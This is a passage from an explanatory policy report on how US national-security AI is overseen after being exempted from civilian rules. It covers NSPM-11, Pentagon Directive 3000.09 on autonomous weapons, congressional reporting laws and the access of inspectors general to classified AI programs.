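# Who oversees national-security AI when civilian AI rules do not apply: inspectors general, congressional committees and Pentagon directives

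## Which AI rules do not reach national-security systems, and which checks remain?

United States government rules require civilian agencies to test an AI system before relying on it for serious decisions, assess its likely effects on people and list it in a public inventory. AI in military and intelligence systems is exempt from these rules. A tool that helps to pick targets, sift intercepted messages or direct troops is subject to other checks, several of them decades older than today's AI: a Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, the inspectors general who audit and investigate agencies from within, the congressional committees that oversee defense and intelligence, and the agencies' own testing, responsible-AI and civil-liberties offices.

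President Trump set the current policy on June 5, 2026, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on AI in national security. It replaced an October 2024 memorandum under which President Biden had banned some uses of AI. NSPM-11 refers to the head of the Department of Defense as the Secretary of War because the department has also used the secondary title Department of War since September 2025.

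### What counts as a national security system

The exemption turns on a term from federal information-security law. NIST's *national security system*, an entry in the glossary of the federal standards institute, carries the definition that Congress wrote into section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code. It takes in any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization runs on the agency's behalf, if the system's function, operation or use meets one of these descriptions:

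- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security.
- It involves command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
- It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if the procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

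The definition has an exception for routine business systems, and NIST gives payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. In the copy of the statute that CustomsMobile hosts, the exception applies only to the last of the definition's five descriptions, which covers systems critical to a mission. A logistics program that runs permanently on a classified network is therefore still a national security system.

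This definition does not address AI or the harm a system could do, so software that translates captured documents has the same legal status as software that nominates targets. The boundary is not always obvious, even to the agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity order signed a week after NSPM-11, orders the creation of a working group to determine which systems in civilian agencies count as national-security systems.

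### How the civilian rules leave these systems out

The main civilian rulebook is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, maintain suitable human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal and take feedback from users. If the system does not comply, the agency must stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer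 can waive a requirement, but must justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

The memorandum does not apply to AI that is a component of a national security system. The exemption depends on how a model is used, so the memorandum applies when an Army personnel office screens job applicants with a commercial language model, but not when an intelligence unit summarizes intercepted calls with the same model.

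OMB added two exemptions that depend on the agency. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices for any of their AI, even in ordinary office systems, though OMB encourages them to. Intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense also do not have to inventory their individual uses of AI. The table shows how the exemptions combine.

| Where the AI runs | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | Inventory of individual AI uses |
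|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, ordinary system | Required | Required, with a public version |
| Department of Defense, ordinary system | Required | Not required |
| Intelligence agency, ordinary system | Encouraged only | Not required |
| Any agency, national security system | Not required | Not required |

OMB's later *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to lean toward reporting a use of AI when in doubt, but its list of exclusions still begins with AI in national security systems and in the intelligence agencies. The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, has the same exclusion, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. As a result, nobody outside government can count or compare the exempt systems.

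The OMB memorandum exempts national-security systems even though many of the most serious uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact will arise in them. OMB's list of such uses includes attack or active defense that could seriously injure people, as well as biometric identification and social media monitoring by law enforcement.

OMB says it excludes national security systems because other policy already governs them. A footnote cites policies such as the Department of Defense's responsible-AI strategy, the intelligence community's principles of AI ethics, and Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. All three come from the institutions whose AI they govern. Civilian agencies, by contrast, follow rules written by an outside office and must report their exceptions to it. The European Union's AI Act similarly excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security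 purposes.

### From banned uses to the chain of command

For about a year and a half, AI exempt from the civilian rules had its own government-wide rules. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. Its full title, listed in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents under *National Security Memorandum on AI*, mentions both the use of AI for national-security objectives and AI's "safety, security, and trustworthiness". A companion framework contained the working rules. It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. It also required them to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, the framework set minimum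 practices much like the civilian ones, including risk assessments, realistic testing, operator training and a yearly inventory.

All of this was presidential policy, not statute, so a later president could cancel it without Congress. Trump did so in NSPM-11, which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces the old rules with four pillars. "Adoption" means getting the most advanced commercial models to national-security staff without delay and removing barriers to their use. "Adaptation" requires agencies to use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers and to build their own only where those do not fit. "Assurance" covers testing and security. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it directs agencies to ensure that no company can switch off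 or alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. "Accountability" prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance.

That last prohibition adds less than it appears to, because it covers only surveillance that was already unlawful. The 2024 framework banned some practices whether or not another law did. NSPM-11 also differs in who must enforce the limits. Commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for them at every level of command. This has some merit, because commanders already answer for their troops' conduct and the weapons they use, and blame is harder to avoid when it falls on one person rather than a review board. But this kind of accountability works mostly after the fact. It also assumes that those in charge would know if a system had gone wrong, and it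 leaves the judgment of the system's risks to the people who most want to use it.

*Speed Over Caution* (2026), a staff summary in the military-affairs magazine Small Wars Journal, found the civil-liberties commitments in NSPM-11 among the clearest in any American AI policy document, but found no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement to enforce them. It also observed that the multi-layered reviews the Biden policy had required before deployment were gone. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, goes further and dismisses the language on rights as lip service. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a framework that speeds up adoption while ensuring responsible use. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible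 AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic-intelligence agency, sees the order as a way to manage the government's dependence on AI that it did not build and cannot replicate.

Small Wars Journal is right about the June 5 text. Whether it is right about the whole policy depends on documents that the text calls for but does not include.

### What NSPM-11 ordered, and what is public

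The most important of those documents is a policy for governing AI in national security systems, due by September 3, 2026. The White House assigned it to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards for these systems. The policy must include "implementation and reporting requirements" and should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate". The drafters could therefore restore some or all of the minimum practices that Trump cancelled in June.

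Under NSPM-12, the White House re-established the committee with four members: the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the NSA. Each acts through a chief information officer or, in the NSA's case, a deputy. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. It can issue directives that bind every agency with a national security system, but its stated business is cybersecurity. Keeping intruders out of a system is a different problem from finding out whether an AI system inside it gives bad advice. Three of the four members also run or represent organizations that heavily use AI that is exempt from civilian rules.

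NSPM-12 requires each agency to keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems and to report serious incidents on them. But the inventory need only give the numbers of systems, so it would not show which of them contain AI or what the AI does.

An update of Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex to NSPM-11 on what the order calls "sensitive national security issues" were also due on the same September date. Other documents were due within 120 days, by October 3, including a joint strategy for AI risk management and standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national-security use. Once the 90-day guidance is out, every agency head concerned must bring the agency's policies into line with it and then review them annually.

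As of early December 2026, no public copy of the governance policy had been found, nor any announcement that it exists. The same is true of the annex, which is less surprising. The drafters may still have met their deadline, because officials could have sent the policy to agencies without releasing it. The White House refers to "publication" when it orders the risk strategy and the testing methods, but not when it orders the governance policy. Later documents may also be harder to trace, because an order of September 29 makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

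The old rules are gone, and the public cannot see their replacement. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the four pillars will reach companies as terms in government contracts. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. The courts are unlikely to act as a check, because NSPM-11, like most presidential orders, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

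### The checks that remain

What is left is a mixture of internal rules, internal watchdogs and Congress. They answer to different people:

- The officials who apply Directive 3000.09 answer to the secretary of defense, who can also rewrite it.
- Inspectors general answer both to the head of their own agency and to Congress.
- The defense and intelligence committees answer to the House and Senate, and through them to voters.
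- Testing offices answer to the military services or the secretary of defense, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing also reports to Congress.
- Responsible-AI offices answer to the leadership of the agency whose AI they review.
- Civil-liberties officers answer to the head of their agency and send periodic reports to Congress.

Of these overseers, only the congressional committees are outside the executive branch. The others work indirectly for the president, whose policy is to speed up AI adoption.

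An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits its programs and investigates waste, fraud and misconduct. The office has its own staff and chooses most of its subjects. It can demand documents, publish findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order the agency to make those changes. The agency either accepts a recommendation or explains why it does not. The president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments with the Senate's consent, and can remove them.

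Congress divides its oversight by subject. An agency's committees of jurisdiction write the laws governing it, question its officials and can subpoena them. For the military, these are the armed services committees, which draft the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), while the appropriations committees decide funding. Each chamber also has a select committee for the intelligence agencies. An AI program that the military runs with intelligence data can fall under several committees at once.

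Secrecy complicates the work of all of them. A classified annex is a part of an order, law or report that only people with the right clearance and a need to know may read. It can have the same authority as the public text and can add exceptions or stricter limits. Someone who has read only the public part of NSPM-11 cannot tell which of these the classified part contains.

A special access program is more tightly restricted than ordinary classified work. Only people on a list of names may see it, so even an official with a top-secret clearance has no access until someone with authority over the program adds that official to the list. An auditor may not know the program exists. AI can run in such programs too. NSPM-12 orders a report on cloud computing for classified work at every level up to and including special access programs, and calls for the report to be coordinated with the plan for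 AI computing under NSPM-11.

The kind of AI system matters too. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A decision-support system only finds, ranks or recommends, and a human approves. A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever matches a radar signature is an autonomous weapon. Software that scans satellite images, marks forty buildings as likely missile stores and ranks them by priority for an officer is decision support, even if the officer approves all forty in a few minutes.

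Both are national security systems, so the civilian rules apply to neither. But the civilian and military rules treat human approval differently. Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact if a decision rests heavily enough on its output, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and a tool whose recommendations a human must approve is not itself a weapon. A targeting aid can therefore influence thousands of strikes without being subject to the one detailed public rule for military AI.

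### Three yardsticks

An office can have the legal power to oversee AI that is exempt from civilian rules and still be unable to do it. Three criteria distinguish the ways this happens.

Expertise is whether the office has people who can examine an AI system. Judging whether a test set resembles battlefield conditions, or whether a model's error rate has risen since an update, takes different training from ordinary audit work such as reading contracts and checking forms for signatures.

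Access is whether those people can get to the system and its records. They need clearances and admission to restricted programs. They also need test results, logs of what the system recommended and what the operators then did, and sometimes the model itself, which may belong to a private company.

Record means what the office has caught. It is the most informative of the three but also the hardest to assess, because many findings are classified. An office with no public findings may have found nothing, never looked, or reported in secret. A published finding by an inspector general or a committee about a specific AI program therefore counts for more here than any description of the office's powers.

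## What does Directive 3000.09 require of autonomous weapons, and what falls outside it?

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires the military to test them realistically and design them so that people can exercise judgment over the use of force. Some must also pass a senior review, in which three top officials approve the weapon before formal development and three approve it before fielding.

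Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty to restrict such weapons, says the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. A replacement was due in September 2026.

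### Who picks the target

The directive classifies a weapon by its operator's role, not by how advanced its software is. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. A weapon with a supervisor who can break off an attack before it does unacceptable damage still counts as autonomous, because it can fire without waiting for permission.

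A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can perform other tasks on its own, such as finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and homing in. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on.

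Whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An officer who fires at four tanks on a ridge has therefore selected the targets, while one who sends a drone to hunt for any tank of a given model in a valley has left the selection to the drone.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive does not depend on whether it uses AI. Israel's Harpy drone, designed several decades ago, can circle an area for up to nine hours, detect signals that match a stored library of enemy radars and attack the source. Gregory Allen uses it as an example of an autonomous weapon in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington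 think tank. A missile that uses AI only to improve its flight path is not autonomous under the directive.

### Human judgment is not a human in the loop

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government defended the term as flexible because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it.

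According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander might meet the rule by studying an area, concluding that the only armor there is the enemy's, and launching a weapon that selects which tanks to attack.

The directive therefore does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each target before the weapon fires. That phrase does not appear in the text. Such a rule would also make the senior review largely unnecessary, since the review exists to decide on weapons that select targets without that approval.

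Even people inside the department have misunderstood the directive. In 2021 a colonel who worked on defenses against small drones said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle, and a four-star general took a similar view of lethal force against people. Allen corrected both. The directive permits the kind of defensive autonomy the colonel thought it forbade, and exempts it from senior review.

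A Pentagon official made the same mistake in June 2026. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news site NOTUS, the official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. This may accurately describe practice. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the national-security law journal Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the department has not ruled out doing so. But the directive does not require a human in the loop, so the department could end the practice without changing the directive.

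### What testing must show

The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. Developers must check the hardware and software, then test the whole weapon under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. They must also test its resistance to cyberattack and analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed and that appears only when the parts work together in a complex setting. If the weapon contains AI, the tests must show that the AI is robust and that its developers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

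The tests are meant to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and keeps its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or get further input from the operator. After initial operational testing, any change to the weapon must be suitably tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

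The directive sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of wrong targets or a minimum number of trials. It leaves thresholds of risk and reliability to work that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Testers acting in good faith could therefore disagree about whether the same weapon passes.

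### The senior review, step by step

The military service or command that wants the weapon must first determine whether the weapon needs senior review. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, an internal advisory body, for an opinion. If it concludes that the weapon is exempt, acquisition rules are supposed to make it document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. Otherwise, it sends a request to the under secretary of defense for policy.

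The two senior approvals come before formal development and before fielding, so research before formal development needs no senior approval. In a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering a product. In other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but operational use of a prototype does.

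The table shows who must approve the weapon at each stage and what they must verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it, along with lawful use |
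| Limits on attacks | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and the planned use accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that developers can quickly correct unintended behavior |
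| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

All three officials must approve a weapon, so any one of them can block it. The directive's flow chart includes an instruction not to develop or field a system that fails the review.

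The working group supports the officials in both rounds. It includes representatives of the three under secretaries, the department's general counsel, its chief digital and AI officer, its director of operational testing and several parts of the Joint Staff. This is a sensible mix of expertise, with testers, lawyers and AI specialists in the same discussion. The reviewers should also have easier access than an outside auditor, since the service has to justify the weapon to get approval. But every member of the group must be a federal employee or a service member on active duty, and everyone who approves a weapon works for the department seeking it.

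An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. Allen had asked in 2022 whether every retraining of a machine-learning model would require a new review. Under the 2023 text a minor update would not, but whether a change is minor or substantial is a matter of judgment.

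In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver.

### What falls outside

Some systems are outside the directive altogether:

- cyber capabilities, however autonomous;
- unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones;
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers to the target;
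- mines and unexploded ordnance;
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

Others must meet the directive's testing and design rules but do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
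- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The Congressional Research Service describes the senior review as also covering some semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 text exempts them.

The defensive exemptions are the easiest to justify, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. The navy has used such weapons for decades. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 version, cited Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun as examples of long-standing autonomy, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive gives no reason for leaving out cyber capabilities. Allen counts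 both cyber capabilities and missile defenses among the autonomous weapons that dozens of militaries already use and broadly accept.

The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA. Human Rights Watch points out that the agency has played an active part in the use of armed drones, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control either. The directive would require two rounds of approval for an attack drone that picks its own targets if the Air Force fielded it, but none if the CIA did.

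### A loitering munition and a language model

The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters most for AI. Two invented examples show why.

The first is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on any vehicle its software identifies as an enemy rocket launcher. The directive covers this drone because it expressly includes guided munitions capable of automated target selection. The operator has chosen an area and a type of vehicle, but a type is not a specific target group, so the drone selects the target and is autonomous. No exemption applies, because the drone attacks instead of defending something and its force is lethal. Unless an earlier approval covers it, the drone needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

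If the drone instead sends the operator a picture and waits for a decision before each dive, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Some real weapons are close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous. According to Just Security, the defense company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in practice an operator has made the final decision to attack.

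A new setting or procedure could turn such a weapon into an autonomous one. The directive therefore generally requires review of a weapon with both modes, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. But the exemption depends on how the department intends the weapon to function, not on everything it can technically do.

A language model might read intelligence reports and give an officer a ranked list of buildings to strike. The officer approves some of them, and aircraft bomb them. On the most natural reading of the directive, the model is not a weapon system, because it carries no warhead and controls no weapon. It would therefore need no senior review, and the directive's rules on testing and human judgment would not apply to it.

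The directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the department's dictionary, so someone could argue that the model is part of a larger weapon and therefore covered by the directive. The model would then have to meet the testing and design rules, but it would still be exempt from senior review, because a semi-autonomous weapon may point out potential targets to an operator as long as the operator makes the decision.

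Top officials would therefore review the drone twice but would not review the model at all, because an officer approves the list. That approval arguably deserves this weight, since the officer can compare the list with other intelligence and is answerable for the decision. But its value as a check depends on how much time and information the officer has. The directive requires a weapon's controls to be understandable and its data sources to be open to audit, but it doesn't apply either requirement to software that only makes recommendations. Maven, the targeting system that US forces used in the 2026 Iran war, raises this problem in practice.

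### Should the definitions change?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 CSIS paper, that the department still pictures an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile. In their view, the more important decisions are moving into the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether the agent is inside a munition or in the software that commands one.

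This proposal would settle the status of a fully automatic chain, in which software picks targets and sends drones to attack them. The current definition arguably covers such a chain already, since the software and drones together select and engage targets, but a military service could submit the drones for review and leave out the software. The proposal would do less about decision-support software because it keeps the "further intervention" test, so a model that gives its target list to an officer would stay outside the definition. To include such a model, the department would need a test more like the one in the civilian rules, which depends on how much a decision relies on the AI's output.

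A Just Security article favors clarifying the existing terms, and shows how the meaning of "specific target group" could become unclear in combat. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the commander's original choice has become a weak form of target selection, and it is hard to say who would be responsible for an unlawful strike. The department could resolve this with a few sentences and should do so, because the answer determines whether such a swarm needs senior review.

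### What the 2023 rewrite changed

The directive is executive policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and has already done so once. Comparing the current text with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows some of what a rewrite can change.

The 2023 version is stricter in several ways. The older text limited attacks to a timeframe, and the newer one also limits them to a geographic area. Reviewers must now consider risks to non-targets, confirm that someone will monitor the weapon after fielding, and see proof that developers can correct it quickly. They must verify 14 items over the two rounds, up from 11. The rewrite also created the working group and added the flow chart.

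Other changes loosened the rules. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman, the country's highest-ranking officer, as a reviewer. The defensive exemptions grew to include weapons that protect drones, as well as networked defenses located away from the base they protect. The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text omits this requirement, though a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would presumably count as autonomous and need review.

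The waiver has also changed since 2012, when it could not cover the legal review and the wording suggested that all three reviewing officials had to request it. Now one official can request it, and the exception for legal review is gone. A separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, so a waiver would not make an unlawful weapon lawful, but it could mean that no senior official checks the legal review before the weapon reaches troops.

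Human Rights Watch also criticizes the wording. The 2012 text stated that testing would "ensure" that weapons worked properly. The 2023 text replaces this with only "sufficient confidence" and drops references to losing control of a weapon. The group also fears that a new definition of "unintended engagement" leaves out harm to bystanders. This objection is weaker because the full definition includes unacceptable collateral damage.

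Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the rewrite, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Advocates and experts it interviewed agreed that the rewrite added guidance for weapon developers but no major new limits. That is broadly right, since the core of the policy survived, but a few changed words altered the waiver significantly and attracted little attention.

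### Three laws that make the department report

Congress has not made the senior review itself compulsory, though the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, would put requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons into law, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on a related effort in committee. So far Congress has required only reports to the defense committees:

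- **Changes.** Section 251 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the notice must describe the change and explain the reasons for it.
- **Approvals and deployments.** Section 1066 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029. The statute, which the archive reproduces as AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, calls for lists of the weapons that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, begun to review or not approved.
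- **Waivers.** Section 130g of title 10 of the US Code requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver. PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* carries the text, under which the secretary must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last.

The waiver law is a provision of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which appears in AGORA as *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The provision also added legal reviews to the yearly lists, so Congress will learn if the department waives one. The 2012 directive did not allow the department to waive legal reviews.

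Under these laws, the committees no longer have to know about a weapon before they can ask about it. But they can be notified of a change or waiver after it is made, when a weapon granted a waiver may already be in use. The yearly reports and the waiver notices must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, so the public version may contain little.

The yearly report also omits weapons that a service judged to be exempt, covering only those that entered the review or received a waiver. If a service wrongly classified an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous, the weapon would not appear on any of the four lists. If the department abolished the senior review, it would have to explain the change to the committees, but none of the three laws would prevent that.

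### How many weapons have been through the review?

There is no known public count of the weapons that officials have approved, refused or exempted by waiver. The last clear figure is from March 2019, when the directive was more than six years old. According to DefenseScoop, a Pentagon spokesperson said then that the department had not yet had to put any weapon through the process. In 2022 Allen wrote that no part of the department had even tried to get a weapon through, and took this as proof of how demanding the process was. This is weak proof, because the record would also be empty if the services built only exempt weapons or classified borderline ones as semi-autonomous.

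The department became less open after the 2023 rewrite. A senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that the new process had started but that the details were classified. Spokespeople declined to discuss any particular weapon and gave no explicit reason. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department still disclosed little about how it applied the directive.

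The first yearly report to Congress was due by December 31, 2025, and was supposed to cover all relevant earlier periods. The defense committees should therefore know whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. No public version of the report has come to light, and there is no public record of what the review has caught.

### The overdue update

NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive. It also ordered an annual review to keep up with AI's rapid development. The White House did not specify whether the senior review should become stricter or looser. The new text must respect the chain of command and match the memorandum's wider policy, which includes both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and testing rigorously.

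Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, thought the schedule too short for a proper analysis of the risks. On June 12 he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions. Gallego (2026) asked:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the recommendations of AI decision-support systems;
- whether the department had assessed if adversaries might exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against hosting US forces;
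- how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy could manipulate a weapon into hitting the wrong people;
- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries;
- whether, and how often, it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory;
- which staff worked on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the department's central office for such weapons, had any of its own.

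Gallego's question about friendly fire departs furthest from the directive, because he treats targeting recommendations as the same kind of danger as autonomous weapons. He wanted answers by June 26. He had received none when NOTUS interviewed him the week after the letter, and no public reply has surfaced since.

Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology and that the military could be trusted to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders do have reason to want reliable weapons, since a faulty one may attack their own troops. That incentive is weaker when the victims are civilians whom the operators never see, or when a faulty recommendation looks convincing. Horowitz did not want to leave everything to the department either, and favored a law to keep humans central to decisions to use force.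 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, stressed that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new directive. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the directive without publicizing it. If it did issue one, Section 251 would still require it to notify the defense committees within 30 days.

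The Defense Department is already expanding its autonomous weapons programs. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. A new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The department's next yearly list of weapons that were reviewed, refused or granted waivers is due to Congress by December 31, 2026.

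## How far can inspectors general look into classified AI programs, and what have they found?

The senior review under Directive 3000.09 covers only certain weapons, but an inspector general can examine any program in the agency, including a targeting aid that never went through that review. The law gives inspectors general access to classified records, although the secretary of defense and the heads of the intelligence agencies can stop an inquiry on national-security grounds.

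Since 2019 the Department of Defense's inspector general has issued at least five reports on AI or the data it uses. The public findings concern overdue policies, missing procedures and poorly controlled data, and none describes an AI model that gave wrong answers.

### Access to every record, unless a top official objects

Several inspectors general share this work. One covers the whole Department of Defense, and some intelligence agencies inside the department also have their own, including the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. The CIA has one too. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who works under the director of national intelligence, can conduct inquiries across all the intelligence agencies.

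The Inspector General Act of 1978 governs most of these offices. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter, lists the NSA alongside the cabinet departments. The inspectors general of the CIA and the Intelligence Community have similar powers under separate laws.

Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code entitles an inspector general to timely access to all records and other materials available to the agency that relate to its programs. No other law can limit this right unless it expressly mentions the inspector general. An official running an AI project therefore cannot withhold a model's test results by citing a general secrecy rule.

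AI programs can be harder to inspect because some of the evidence may belong to the company that built the model. If the agency does not have the company's records, the inspector general can subpoena them, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The defense inspector general can also compel testimony from people outside the government after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. In principle, the office could question a contractor's engineers under oath about why a model behaved differently after an update.

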